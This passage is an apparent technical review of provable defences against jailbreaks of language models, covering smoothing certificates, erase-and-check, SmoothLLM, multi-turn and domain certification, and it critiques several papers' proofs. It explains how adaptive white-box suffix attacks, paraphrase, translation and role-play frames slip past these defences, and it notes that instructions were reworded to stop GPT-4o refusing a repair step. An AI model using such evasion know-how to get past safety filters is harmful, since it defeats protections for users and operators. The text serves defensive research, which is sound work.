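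With a realistic vocabulary, random replacement has almost no advantage over masking. At a noise rate of 0.1, α is about 0.000002, so a $p_A$ of 0.951 guarantees a score of 0.051002, compared with 0.051 for masking. Chen and colleagues proved that, for noise rates up to $1 - 1/|\mathcal{V}|$ and the same $p_A$, the radius for random replacement is never smaller than for masking, and that the two become equal as the vocabulary grows. They compared the kernels at twelve combinations of noise rate and $p_A$, and the radii differed in only one, where $p_A$ was 0.93754, just short of the 0.937546 that masking needs for a radius of two.

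In theory, the two methods differ greatly when $p_A$ is exactly 1. Random replacement then gives an unlimited radius, because every sequence of the prompt's length is a possible copy and the detector must flag them all, harmful or not. Masking still guarantees only $\beta^d$.

In practice, the same $p_A$ is harder to reach with random replacement than with masking, because a mask shows where information is missing, while a random token may look like part of the request. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to restore the original text before detection, it tended to change too many words, often replacing harmful words with benign ones.

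### Why p_A alone allows no better bound

No proof can improve on the knapsack bound if it uses only $p_A$ to describe the detector. The knapsack solution is itself a possible detector, with exactly the observed $p_A$ on the original prompt and exactly the guaranteed score on the attacked one. Any higher guarantee would be false for that detector, which the measured $p_A$ does not rule out.

With masking, if the attacker changes two tokens, the worst-case detector flags copies only when at least one of the two original tokens is visible. At a noise rate of 0.1, 99% of copies of the original prompt meet this condition, so the detector can reach a $p_A$ of 0.951 without flagging any copy in which both tokens are masked. Neither original token appears in any copy of the attacked prompt, so the score there is zero.

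Real detectors usually draw on the whole request, so this worst case is far too pessimistic for most pairs of tokens. The bound cannot account for this because, as Chen and colleagues show, it is the same for every attacked prompt at a given distance. Relabelling positions and tokens turns any of these prompts into any other without changing the probabilities. The verifier therefore doesn't have to search the hundreds of billions of pairs of substitutions described earlier, but the bound also treats replacing "a" in the forgery request as potentially just as damaging as replacing "forge".

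Certifying a larger radius from the same verdicts requires more information about the detector. If every verdict is known to be a plain yes or no, items in the knapsack problem can't be split, and the bound stays the same or rises. But solving this version exactly can take exponential time, and Chen and colleagues did not use it in their experiments. They leave two other ideas for future work. One is to measure the detection rate on several related prompts and require the worst-case detector to match all of them, which would rule out some of the strangest candidates. The other is to assume a Lipschitz bound on the detector, though smoothing was meant to avoid the need for one.

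### Estimating the detection rate

The proof uses the exact value of $p_A$, which the verifier can compute if the prompt is short and the detector always gives the same verdict on the same text. A nine-token prompt has only 512 possible mask patterns, so the verifier can run the detector on all of them and add up the probabilities. A 20-token prompt has about a million patterns and a 40-token prompt about a trillion, so for longer prompts the verifier has to estimate $p_A$ from a random sample.

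A raw estimate could be too high by luck and produce a false certificate. Verifiers therefore replace it with a lower confidence bound, usually by the Clopper–Pearson method. This method finds the range of detection rates under which the observed number of harmful verdicts, or more, would not be too surprising, and takes its lower end. At 99% confidence, "too surprising" means a probability below 1%. If all *n* copies receive harmful verdicts, the lower bound is simply

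$$\underline{p_A} = 0.01^{1/n}$$

For 100 copies this gives about 0.955, and for a million about 0.999995. Using a lower bound is safe because the guaranteed score never falls when $p_A$ rises. If the true rate is higher than the bound, the certificate is still valid but more conservative than necessary.

The procedure therefore produces an invalid certificate for a given prompt at most 1% of the time. An attacker cannot raise this risk, because the sampling happens on the original prompt before any attack. An invalid certificate also doesn't imply that a successful attack exists, since the bound covers the worst possible detector and the real one may be better.

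Certifying larger radii takes many more samples. At a noise rate of 0.1 and the threshold of 0.000046, even a detector that never misses needs at least 461 copies to certify two substitutions, about 4,800 for three and about 85,000 for four. Sampling also removes the theoretical advantage of random replacement. For one substitution, that advantage becomes substantial only when $p_A$ exceeds about 0.999998, and a million harmful verdicts in a row are too few to establish such a high rate.

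Chen and colleagues used a million altered copies of each harmful prompt, and computing all their certificates took about two weeks on eight NVIDIA H800 processors. For vision-language models, Seferis and colleagues argue that certification can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with little loss. Their result is for noise on images, where the radius shrinks gradually as the lower bound falls, whereas in text the radius shrinks in whole steps. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their results for smaller samples, using a tenth as many left the average radius unchanged, and using a hundredth as many reduced it by about 15%.

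Chen and colleagues also set the threshold τ by sampling. They made 100,000 noisy copies of each of a set of ordinary prompts. If the detector flags none of a prompt's copies, the true flagging rate for that prompt is below 0.000046 with 99% confidence, and they used this figure as τ. They chose the threshold on the same prompts they used to check for false alarms, and they do not claim that the false-alarm rate on other benign prompts is zero.

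A working filter also has to estimate the score of each incoming prompt from a limited number of altered copies. The certificate covers the exact average, so a filter that runs too few copies may let through a prompt that the certificate covers. If an attacked prompt's true score is just above the threshold, there is only about a 4.5% chance that even one of 1,000 copies receives a harmful verdict, and the filter needs about 100,000 copies to raise that chance to 99%. When the guaranteed score is 0.051, 100 copies are enough for a 99.5% chance of at least one harmful verdict.

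### Keeping a fixed number of tokens

Instead of masking each token independently, the noise can keep exactly *k* of the prompt's *N* tokens and hide the rest. After *d* substitutions, the two prompts share the copies in which all *k* visible tokens are unchanged. The probability of this is

$$\rho = \binom{N-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

and the same argument as before gives a guaranteed score of $p_A - (1-\rho)$.

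Suppose the noise keeps 5 of 20 tokens and hides the rest. One changed token is hidden with probability 15/20, or 0.75. The probability that all changed tokens are hidden falls to (15 × 14)/(20 × 19), or about 0.553, for two changes and about 0.399 for three. Under majority vote the threshold is 0.5, so $p_A$ has to exceed $1.5 - \rho$, where $\rho$ is the probability that all changed tokens are hidden. Certifying against one substitution therefore requires a $p_A$ above 0.75, and two require about 0.947. Three would require about 1.10, so no detector can be certified against three substitutions, because $p_A$ is a probability and cannot exceed 1.

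This test is hard to pass under majority vote because ρ itself has to exceed one half. The probability of hiding a single changed token is the share of tokens that the noise hides, so a method that leaves half the prompt or more visible to the detector cannot certify even one substitution. With a threshold close to zero, the same noise would certify three substitutions at a $p_A$ of about 0.60. But the detector would have to recognise harmful requests from five tokens, and the low threshold would turn occasional mistakes on benign prompts into false alarms.

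### Filling the gaps first

Detectors often do badly on text with gaps, which lowers $p_A$ and therefore the radius. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues proposed self-denoising, in which the language model fills the gaps itself before classifying the text. The filled-in text depends only on the masked copy, so identical copies still get the same treatment, and the proof can be applied to the two steps as a single detector. When the masks cover most of the text, guesses at the missing words may be misleading, so the method deletes the masks instead.

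They tested the idea with Alpaca, an early open model, on film reviews and news articles. When an attacker could change 5% of the words, certified accuracy was 11.5% higher on the reviews and 26.3% higher on the news than with RanMask, an earlier method by Zeng and colleagues that masks words without restoring them. Zhang and colleagues list slow running time as a limitation, mainly because estimating the smoothed score takes many runs of the model, as in all randomised smoothing. Filling in the masked words adds to the running time.

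Chen and colleagues also repair each copy before detection, mostly with a diffusion language model, which is trained to reverse this kind of noise. When they used Vicuna and Llama-3 instead, the models followed the repair instructions so badly that the certified radius was zero. GPT-4o could repair masked copies, but only after the instructions told it to recover the text even if it was harmful, because it had often refused under earlier versions.

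Repair can also change whether a request looks harmful. In one example from Chen and colleagues, it turned a request to "hack into" a network into one to "log into" it, and a detector may well pass such a copy. The opposite mistake can get a harmless question blocked when the threshold is very low. Suppose the noise hides "verify" in a tenth of the copies of the pharmacist's question, and the repair model fills in "forge" in a thousandth of those. If the detector flags these copies, the score is at least 0.0001, more than twice the threshold of 0.000046, and the smoothed detector blocks the question.

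### A smaller subtraction that needs an assumption

Some methods subtract less than $1-\rho$ from $p_A$. A substitution can remove verdicts of "harmful" only from copies in which a changed token is visible, so $p_A$ can fall by at most $\gamma(1-\rho)$, where $\gamma$ is the share of those copies that the detector originally flagged. According to Zhang and colleagues, Levine and Feizi set $\gamma$ to 1 in their work on images, which never understates the loss, whereas Zeng and colleagues approximated $\gamma$ by $p_A$.

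The approximation assumes that the detector flags copies at the same rate whether or not the changed words are visible, and an attacker will choose words for which this is false. Suppose an attacker replaces "forge" with "verify" in a 20-token prompt, and the noise keeps 5 tokens in each copy. "Forge" is then visible in 25% of the copies of the original prompt. The detector flags all of these and 60% of the others, so $p_A$ is 0.70. With γ set to 0.70, the calculated drop from one substitution is at most 0.175, which leaves a score of 0.525, and majority vote certifies the prompt. But if the detector flags none of the copies that show "verify", the real score is 0.45 and the altered prompt passes as benign. With γ set to 1, the bound is also 0.45, so the prompt is not certified.

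Wang and colleagues use the same approximation in CluCERT and state the independence assumption behind it. Unlike self-denoising, CluCERT fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, taken from a dictionary or from nearby embeddings, then groups the copies by meaning and counts votes only in the largest group. Filling the gaps with synonyms made generating copies about 6.8 times faster than having a language model fill them.

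Both changes undermine the proof. The masking argument requires the two prompts to produce identical copies whenever the noise hides the changed word, but a synonym depends on the word it replaces. "Forge" may become "counterfeit" and "verify" may become "check", so the two prompts no longer share those copies.

After the grouping step, the votes measure a label's share within the largest group instead of across all copies. Suppose 400 of 1,000 copies fall into the largest group and the detector flags 380 of them, along with 240 of the other 600. The share is 95% within the group but 62% overall, and the bound applies only to the overall share. An attack might also change which group is largest. Wang and colleagues prove that grouping increases the radius if it raises the leading label's share and lowers the others, but this does not show that the original bound holds for the higher share.

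They tested their method with ChatGPT-3.5 on film reviews (SST-2), news articles (AG News) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), using 1,000 copies per text and 95% confidence. All the methods in the table were tested on the same shortened texts.

| Average reported radius, in words | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMask | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
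| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Grouping adds at most 0.13 to the average, which is a small improvement even if the certificates are valid. The abstract mentions jailbreak defence, but the reported certificates cover only these three tasks.

### A certificate described as deterministic

The largest radii for harmful prompts come from Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, keeps the system prompt and formatting intact and hides a random part of the user's text. It blocks the model's attention to the hidden tokens instead of deleting them, so the remaining tokens keep their positions. They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests with tokens missing, which raises $p_A$ without changing the proof.

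The certificate from Cheng and colleagues is probabilistic, like the others, because they estimate $p_A$ from 100,000 random copies at 99.9% confidence, although they describe it as deterministic. For short prompts, they could have made it deterministic with fewer model runs. Keeping 14 of 20 tokens allows only 38,760 selections, few enough to run them all. Keeping 28 of 40 allows about 5.6 billion, which makes sampling unavoidable.

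A more serious problem is the condition they use to calculate the radius. Their theorem certifies a prompt if the leading label's share exceeds the other label's by more than $1 - 2\rho$, but their proof gives a stricter threshold of $2 - 2\rho$, which is the majority-vote condition from the 20-token example.

The difference is large enough to certify prompts that are not robust. Suppose the noise keeps 70% of the tokens, so ρ is 0.3 for one substitution, and a detector flags every copy that contains "forge" and one in 30 of the rest. It then judges 71% of the copies harmful and 29% benign. The gap of 0.42 exceeds $1 - 2\rho = 0.4$, so the theorem certifies one substitution. But replacing "forge" with "verify" can cut the share of harmful verdicts to 1%.

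Under the condition in the proof, a certified radius above zero requires a gap above 1.4 when 70% of the tokens are kept. A gap between two shares cannot exceed 1, so no prompt can have such a radius at this setting, yet Cheng and colleagues report an average of 14.6 tokens in their tests with an automated suffix attack. When exactly half the tokens are kept, the proof also certifies nothing, but they report an average of 18.4. When exactly 30% are kept, it certifies at most one substitution, but they report an average of 22.5.

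The weaker condition does not explain the average of 14.6 either. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same verdict, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.99993, and the weaker condition then requires ρ above about 0.000069. With 70% of the tokens visible, ρ is at most $0.3^d$, which falls to 0.000066 at eight substitutions, so the radius cannot exceed seven. The claimed coverage is also too broad, because the threat model includes insertions and deletions, while the proof compares two prompts position by position and covers only substitutions.

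In the attack tests, which do not depend on the theorem, the suffix attack succeeded 84.2% of the time against the original Llama-3 model and 1.2% of the time against the smoothed version. These figures give only an upper bound on robustness, because a stronger attack could succeed more often.

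## Guarantees that narrow the attack or add an assumption

Valid smoothing certificates cover only a few substitutions, which can be anywhere in the prompt. A guarantee can have a larger radius if it covers fewer kinds of attack or relies on an unproved assumption about how attacks behave. Some guarantees bound a probability instead of a radius.

### Deleting the suffix

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* introduced erase-and-check, a defence against adversarial suffixes. The operator chooses a maximum erase length *d* and a filter, which can be any detector. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on until *d* tokens are gone. If it flags any of these versions, the system blocks the prompt.

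Suppose an attacker adds three tokens to the nine-token forgery request, and *d* is 5. The filter checks versions with 12, 11, 10, 9, 8 and 7 tokens. The nine-token version is the original request, so the system blocks the attack if the filter flags that request on its own.

In general, let *P* be a harmful prompt that the filter flags, and let α be a suffix of *l* tokens, where *l* ≤ *d*. Removing the last *l* tokens of *P* + α leaves *P*, whatever α contains, and the filter checks this version because *l* ≤ *d*. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ suffixes of 20 tokens, and the proof covers all of them without using a margin or a Lipschitz constant.

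The proof assumes that the added text leaves the request's own tokens intact. If an attacker types "!" after the final question mark, a tokenizer may merge the two into one token. Deleting that token also removes the question mark, so none of the versions the filter checks exactly matches the original request. The filter would probably still flag the request, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

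Every prompt the filter flags has a certified radius of at least *d* appended tokens, and the other prompts have no certificate. The share of certified prompts therefore equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts and does not change as *d* grows. A filter based on Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts. A small classifier, DistilBERT, flagged all 120 of its test prompts after fine-tuning. Without erasing, the same fine-tuned classifier missed every attacked prompt once an automated attack could add 12 tokens.

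An operator can remove the limit on suffix length by checking every prefix of the prompt, which takes one check per token.

Llama 2's classifications vary from run to run, so its certificate is a probability. If the filter flags a request 90% of the time, the certificate guarantees a 90% chance of blocking each attempt. That still allows a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets through.

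These radii are not comparable with the two-token radius that Chen and colleagues certified. Replacing "forge" with "copy" is a single substitution, but erase-and-check covers it only if the filter also flags the new request.

### False alarms and running time

Each extra version the filter checks is another chance to wrongly flag a safe prompt. With *d* set to 20, the Llama 2 filter let through 97% of 520 safe prompts written by ChatGPT, and the DistilBERT filter let through 98% of 120.

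A better filter cannot prevent every false alarm. Suppose a teacher writes, "'How do I forge a doctor's signature?' is a question one of my students asked. What should I say?" Deleting everything after the quoted question leaves the forgery request, which the filter has to flag for the certificate to hold. Because the teacher's message is that request plus a suffix, the guarantee requires the system to block it too.

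Erase-and-check can also cover tokens added inside the request, but the filter must then check many more versions. If the attacker inserts one block, the filter tries removing every block of up to *d* consecutive tokens. If the added tokens may be scattered, it tries removing every set of up to *d* tokens. The table gives the number of versions when *d* is 6.

| Position of the added tokens | 20-token prompt | 500-token prompt |
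|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 106 | 2,986 |
| Scattered | 60,460 | about 21 trillion |

In tests with DistilBERT, removing blocks of up to 30 tokens took 0.30 seconds per prompt, and 98.3% of safe prompts passed. Removing scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. Llama 2 was slower and made more mistakes, so its tests stopped at blocks of 12 tokens and three scattered tokens.

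Most of the safe prompts in these tests were probably short. The running time barely changed when the maximum block grew from 10 tokens to 30, as expected if few prompts had more than 20 tokens to remove. The 98.3% is therefore weak evidence about long safe prompts. For a 500-token email and blocks of up to 20 tokens, the filter has to check 9,811 versions. If it wrongly flagged one version in 10,000, independently each time, it would block more than 60% of such emails. Mistakes on similar versions tend to occur together, so the actual share could be lower.

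Skipping some of the versions saves time but loses the certificate, because the original request may be among those skipped. A variant that checked a random 30% of the versions still detected more than 90% of attacked prompts, taking under 0.03 seconds per prompt.

### Assuming that attacks are fragile

SmoothLLM adds an assumption about the attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) presents it as a randomised defence against jailbreaks. SmoothLLM makes *N* copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and has the model answer each one. It then takes a majority vote on whether the answers are jailbroken and returns an answer that agrees with the vote.

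Its guarantee assumes that the attacker's suffix is "*k*-unstable", meaning that the attack fails whenever *k* or more characters of the suffix change. The chance that the noise changes that many can then be calculated by counting. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) gives the example of a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, where the noise changes 24 characters of the prompt. If *k* is 6, about 97.8% of the copies have enough changes in the suffix to stop the attack. With ten copies, the vote blocks the attack more than 99.999% of the time.

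Here *k* counts the characters that the defender changes, so it is not a certified radius. A larger *k* is worse for the defender because the attack still works under more noise.

The premise is very strong because it requires the attack to fail for every string of the same length that differs from the suffix in at least *k* characters. If an attacker finds two working suffixes of equal length for the same request, and they differ in at least *k* characters, the premise is false for both.

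Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested it on Llama 2 and Vicuna, each with seven billion parameters. They took 500 harmful prompts and two attacks, GCG, which produces suffixes that are often nonsensical, and PAIR, which produces readable prompts. As more characters changed, the success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. The curve

$$\text{success rate after } i \text{ changes} \approx a\,e^{-bi} + c$$

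fitted the results well. They explain the decay by supposing that an attack depends on a few critical characters, and that each random change has the same chance of hitting one. The constant *c* is the share of attempts that keep working however many characters change. The table shows values calculated from their fitted curves for GCG on Llama 2.

| Characters changed | Success rate, scattered changes | Success rate, one block |
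|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.1% | 17.5% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| Limit of the curve | 1.3% | 4.3% |

They therefore replace the premise with a weaker one, in which the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once *k* or more characters change. A copy is then safe with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{the noise changes at least } k \text{ characters of the suffix}]$$

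Setting ε to zero recovers the original guarantee. In a worked example, an organisation accepts an ε of 0.05, which the curve for scattered changes reaches at *k* = 6. Each copy is then safe at least 92.9% of the time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies for a 95% chance of blocking the attack, but by their formula two are enough, because a tied vote counts as safe. When the noise changes one block instead, reaching an ε of 0.05 takes 28 characters, more than the 24 that change in the example. No value of *k* gives an ε below 0.043.

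The formula also requires ε to hold for the particular suffix under attack, but the measured rate is an average over many suffixes. Suppose five suffixes in 100 survive every change and the other 95 never do. The average success rate is 5%, and with ten copies the formula predicts that about two attacks in 100,000 will succeed. But the vote fails on all five surviving suffixes. Majority voting protects against an unlucky choice of noise, but not against a suffix that noise rarely disrupts.

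An attacker who knows about the defence will look for such suffixes, and a curve fitted to existing attacks does not limit what that search can find. PAIR's success rate already falls more slowly than GCG's and levels off higher, presumably because a few typing errors seldom change the meaning of a readable request. Kumarappan and Mehrotra exclude attackers who adapt a suffix to the noisy copies, and they advise refitting the curve for each model and attack.

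Within those limits, the result still helps operators plan. It shows how the number of copies, the amount of noise and an attack's fragility combine, and therefore which known attack needs the most protection. Its premise is also expressed as a number, so new tests can show if it is wrong.

### Certificates for whole conversations

In a conversation, an attacker has several chances and can build on the model's earlier replies. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, set out to certify a minimum probability that every reply in the first *t* turns is safe. In their main tests, the attacker may change up to five characters in each message after reading the previous replies.

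The simplest way to combine the per-turn guarantees is to multiply their probabilities. Suppose that from any safe point in the conversation, and for any allowed edit, the next turn stays safe with probability at least *p*. Then all *t* turns stay safe with probability at least $p^t$. With *p* at 0.95, this lower bound is about 60% for ten turns and 36% for twenty.

Liu and colleagues try to improve on this by assuming what they call safety persistence. They represent the conversation so far as an embedding and measure its distance from the nearest unsafe embedding. They assume that, with probability at least β, the next turn is safe and keeps at least a fixed fraction of that distance. Applying this assumption over *t* turns gives a bound of $\beta^t$, which they present as an improvement when β is larger than *p*.

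But β cannot be larger than *p*, because a turn that is safe and also keeps enough distance is at most as likely as a turn that is safe. This holds for every state and every edit, so it holds for the worst case too, and $\beta^t$ never exceeds $p^t$.

They also sort conversations into clusters by their embeddings, and bound the safety of staying in a cluster separately from the safety of moving to another. This can help if the riskier moves are rare. Their final formula, which combines clusters with persistence, equals the cluster bound multiplied by β once for every move, so it can't be larger than the cluster bound alone. For Llama 2 after five turns, they report 0.36 for the combined bound and 0.34 for clusters alone, a gain the theorem does not support.

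| Model | Turns | Bound from multiplying, $p^t$ | Reported combined bound | Conversations that stayed safe in escalation tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 58% |
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 46% |
| Vicuna-7B | 10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 30% |

Even the lower figures depend on estimates. Both *p* and β are meant to be worst cases over all safe states and all allowed edits, but Liu and colleagues estimate the safety rates from 100 samples per cluster. If 95 of 100 random edits lead to a safe reply, an attacker can still choose one of the other five. Liu and colleagues also show how to derive β from Lipschitz constants, which would avoid sampling, but in many practical settings the possible movement in one turn is larger than the distance to the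 unsafe region, and the derivation then gives a β of zero.

The escalation tests in the last column used fixed sequences of messages that moved step by step towards a harmful request. These messages go far beyond five-character edits, so the bound does not apply to them, although Liu and colleagues take the results as confirmation that it holds. They acknowledge that the certificate does not cover such attacks, and they cite earlier work in which an adaptive version of the attack succeeded almost every time in fewer than ten turns.

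### Any prompt, one reply at a time

*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for every possible prompt, so it does not depend on how much an attacker changes the prompt. The paper considers an attacker who wants to use a chatbot built for one subject, such as health advice, for something else. The certificate limits the probability that the system gives any particular off-topic reply.

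Their method, VALID, uses a second, smaller language model as a guide. Emde and colleagues train the guide only on text from the permitted subject, and it never sees the user's prompt. The main model *L* proposes a reply *y* of *N* tokens to the prompt *x*. The system compares $L(y \mid x)$, the probability that the main model gives this reply, with $G(y)$, the probability that the guide gives it. It returns the reply only if

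$$L(y \mid x) \le 2^{cN}\, G(y)$$

where the operator chooses the constant *c*. Otherwise it asks for another reply, and after *T* failed attempts it declines to answer.

In a single attempt, the system returns *y* with probability $L(y \mid x)$ if *y* passes the test, and never if it fails. Either way the probability is at most $2^{cN}G(y)$. Over *T* attempts it is therefore at most

$$T \cdot 2^{cN}\, G(y)$$

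The prompt does not appear in this expression, so no rewording or suffix can raise the limit.

For a 20-token reply with *c* = 3 and one attempt, $2^{cN}$ is about $10^{18}$. If the guide gives an off-topic reply an average probability of 0.01 per token, $G(y)$ is $10^{-40}$ and the limit is about $10^{-22}$. For a medical reply with an average of 0.2 per token, the limit is above 1, so it does not restrict the reply.

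Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. They set *c* so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic samples. In all three cases, 95% of the off-topic test samples then had a limit below $10^{-10}$. In the medical test, getting every off-topic sample below $10^{-5}$ required rejecting about 15% of on-topic ones. At that setting, the score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. It fell to 47.7% when the limit was $10^{-10}$.

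These limits apply to each reply separately, and the possible off-topic replies are extremely numerous. If 100,000 of them each had a probability of $10^{-5}$, the system could be off topic every time without violating the certificate. Emde and colleagues recognise that summing the limits over all forbidden replies is intractable, so they check a finite dataset instead. They suggest a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one reply from the forbidden set per year. That limit is low enough if the set contains a single reply, but if it contains 1,000, the limit allows about 300 forbidden replies a year.

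The guarantee also covers only the subject of a reply, not its safety. A reply that recommends a dangerous dose is still medical text, and Emde and colleagues say that their small guide may fail to distinguish sentences that look alike but have opposite meanings. Because the guide does not take the prompt as input, it can also accept a reply that fits the subject but not the question. In their example, a tax chatbot that is allowed to answer "Once a year" to a question about tax returns could give the same answer to a question about showers.

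Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, try to fix the weak guide. Their method, PRISM, fine-tunes a pretrained model with about one billion parameters on 20,000 on-topic and 20,000 off-topic examples. One variant trains the guide to give on-topic text a high probability and off-topic text a low one. Another turns it into a classifier. They report that both reject off-topic text better than VALID and give tighter limits. The proof still holds because it requires only a positive score that the prompt cannot affect, so $G(y)$ need not be a probability. PRISM still does not bound the total probability of all off-topic replies.

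### Certifying a rate

A tester can also certify how often a system fails on conversations drawn at random from a stated source. If a random sample of 1,000 conversations contains no harmful reply, the Clopper–Pearson method gives 99% confidence that fewer than 0.46% of conversations from that source would contain one. The calculation doesn't require the model's weights, and it covers paraphrases, long conversations or anything else the source contains.

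A guarantee based on randomly sampled conversations gives little protection against someone who chooses the conversation. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 always produces forgery instructions. A random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Small samples also leave a wide margin of error. Liu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each setting and reported an error of at most five percentage points. But GPT-4o stayed safe in 78 of the 100 conversations, which gives a 95% interval of about 69% to 86%. That interval applies only to their fixed escalation sequences.

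Erase-and-check guarantees an average detection rate that holds for any allowed suffix. For harmful prompts drawn from any distribution, this rate is at least the filter's average detection rate on the unaltered prompts. If the 120 prompts that DistilBERT flagged were a random sample from some source, we could say with 99% confidence that the system blocks at least 96% of harmful prompts from that source, whatever suffix of up to *d* tokens an attacker adds.

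| Guarantee | Threat model | Assumption | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | Up to *d* added tokens | The filter flags the original request, and the added text does not merge with its tokens | The system blocks every such variant | Substitutions, longer additions, false alarms |
| SmoothLLM, original | A suffix not adapted to the noise | The attack always fails once *k* characters change | A high chance that the vote blocks the attack | Whether any real suffix meets the premise |
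| SmoothLLM, revised | A suffix not adapted to the noise | The attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once *k* characters change | A somewhat lower chance of blocking it | Whether ε holds for new attacks, or for each suffix |
| Multi-turn certificate | A few character edits per message | The worst-case safety of one turn, *p*, is known | All *t* replies are safe with probability at least $p^t$ | The larger reported figures, and attacks that reword or escalate |
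| Domain certification | Any prompt | The guide gives off-topic replies a low score | A limit on the probability of each reply | The total over all off-topic replies, and harmful replies on the permitted subject |
| Certified rate | Conversations drawn at random | Future conversations come from the same source | A limit on the harmful rate, at a chosen confidence | Conversations that an attacker selects |

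## Certified radii set against real jailbreaks

The optimised suffixes that researchers use to test defences usually add about 20 tokens to a harmful request. When Chen and colleagues certified a set of short harmful requests against token substitutions anywhere in the prompt, their best average radius was 2.02 tokens. A standard attack therefore involves about ten times as many tokens as that proof covers.

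Better proofs could close only part of this gap. Chen and colleagues estimate that about three well-chosen substitutions remove the harmful meaning from an average request in their benchmark. A detector that classified every variant correctly would therefore have a radius of about two on such a request, and no accurate detector could have a radius of 20. Erase-and-check covers 20-token suffixes, but only by blocking some harmless prompts that contain a harmful request.

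### How far ordinary rewording moves a prompt

An attacker can leave the certified set without an optimised suffix. The harmless question "How do I bake bread at home?" has eight tokens if each word and punctuation mark is one token and we ignore spaces. The table gives the number of changes in four edited versions, padded with blank tokens to equalise lengths for the Hamming distance. We assume that the tokenizer splits "braed" into "bra" and "ed".

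| Edit | New text | Hamming distance | Levenshtein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters swapped | How do I bake braed at home? | 5 | 2 |
| Paraphrase | What is the recipe for homemade bread? | 7 | 7 |
| German translation | Wie backe ich zu Hause Brot? | 8 | 7 |
| Role-play frame | You are a baker talking to an apprentice. How do I bake bread at home? | 17 | 9 |

All four versions are outside a Hamming certificate of radius two, including the one with a typing error. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together. A common word such as "bread" gets its own token, but "braed" is rare, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter tokens. Swapping the two letters therefore replaces one token, adds another and shifts the rest of the sentence one place to the right.

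Certificates measured in other units cover the typing error more easily. A token-level Levenshtein certificate of radius two would cover it, and so would a character-level certificate of radius two, because the swap changes two characters. For GPT-4o with SmoothLLM's character noise, Chen and colleagues certified an average of 3.84 characters. On an average prompt, that covers one swap but not two, which would change four characters.

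Neither unit helps with the paraphrase or the translation, which keep almost none of the original tokens. The role-play frame leaves the question intact and adds a single block of nine tokens, so the version of erase-and-check that removes blocks would cover it. That version would not cover a frame that is longer than the operator's limit or also rewords the request.

### Attacks with full access to the defence

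Chen and colleagues ran white-box attacks on three open models, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 50 harmful prompts and 20-token suffixes. Of the four deterministic defences, one rejects improbable text and the other three add text to the prompt: examples of refusals, a reminder to behave safely, or a protective text found by training. The remaining defences randomly alter the prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that the defended models still refused, as a range across the three models. In the middle column, the attacker prepared the suffix on the undefended model without knowing about the defence.

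| Defence | Attacker without access to the defence | Attacker with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Four deterministic defences | 70–100% | 0–2% |
| Random token replacement | 92–100% | 82–86% |
| Random token masking | 86–100% | 80–88% |
| SmoothLLM | not reported | 62–68% |

Eleven of the twelve combinations of deterministic defence and model fell to 0%, and the twelfth kept one prompt in 50. Chen and colleagues caution that these defences may still be useful, since most attackers have less access. But the two columns show that a high score means little if the attacker has not adapted to the defence. Against Llama-3-8B with the filter for improbable text, allowing a search up to five times as long also raised the attack's success rate from 88% to 99.3%.

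The randomised defences look much stronger, but the scores are only upper bounds, and Chen and colleagues consider them much too high. Random changes make the attacker's feedback noisy. Suppose a new version of a suffix raises the chance of success from 10% to 12%. The attacker would have to run the old and new versions several thousand times each to tell this improvement from luck. A search limited to fewer runs may fail even though a working suffix exists.

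A certificate gives a lower bound on the true radius and a successful attack gives an upper bound, but the two experiments by Chen and colleagues are hard to combine because the attacks targeted complete chatbots with a noise rate of 0.25, while the main certificates are for detectors with a noise rate of 0.1. At the paper's threshold, masking cannot certify 20 substitutions at either noise rate, so no prompts are proven robust at that distance. The true share of robust prompts could be anywhere from zero to the measured share.

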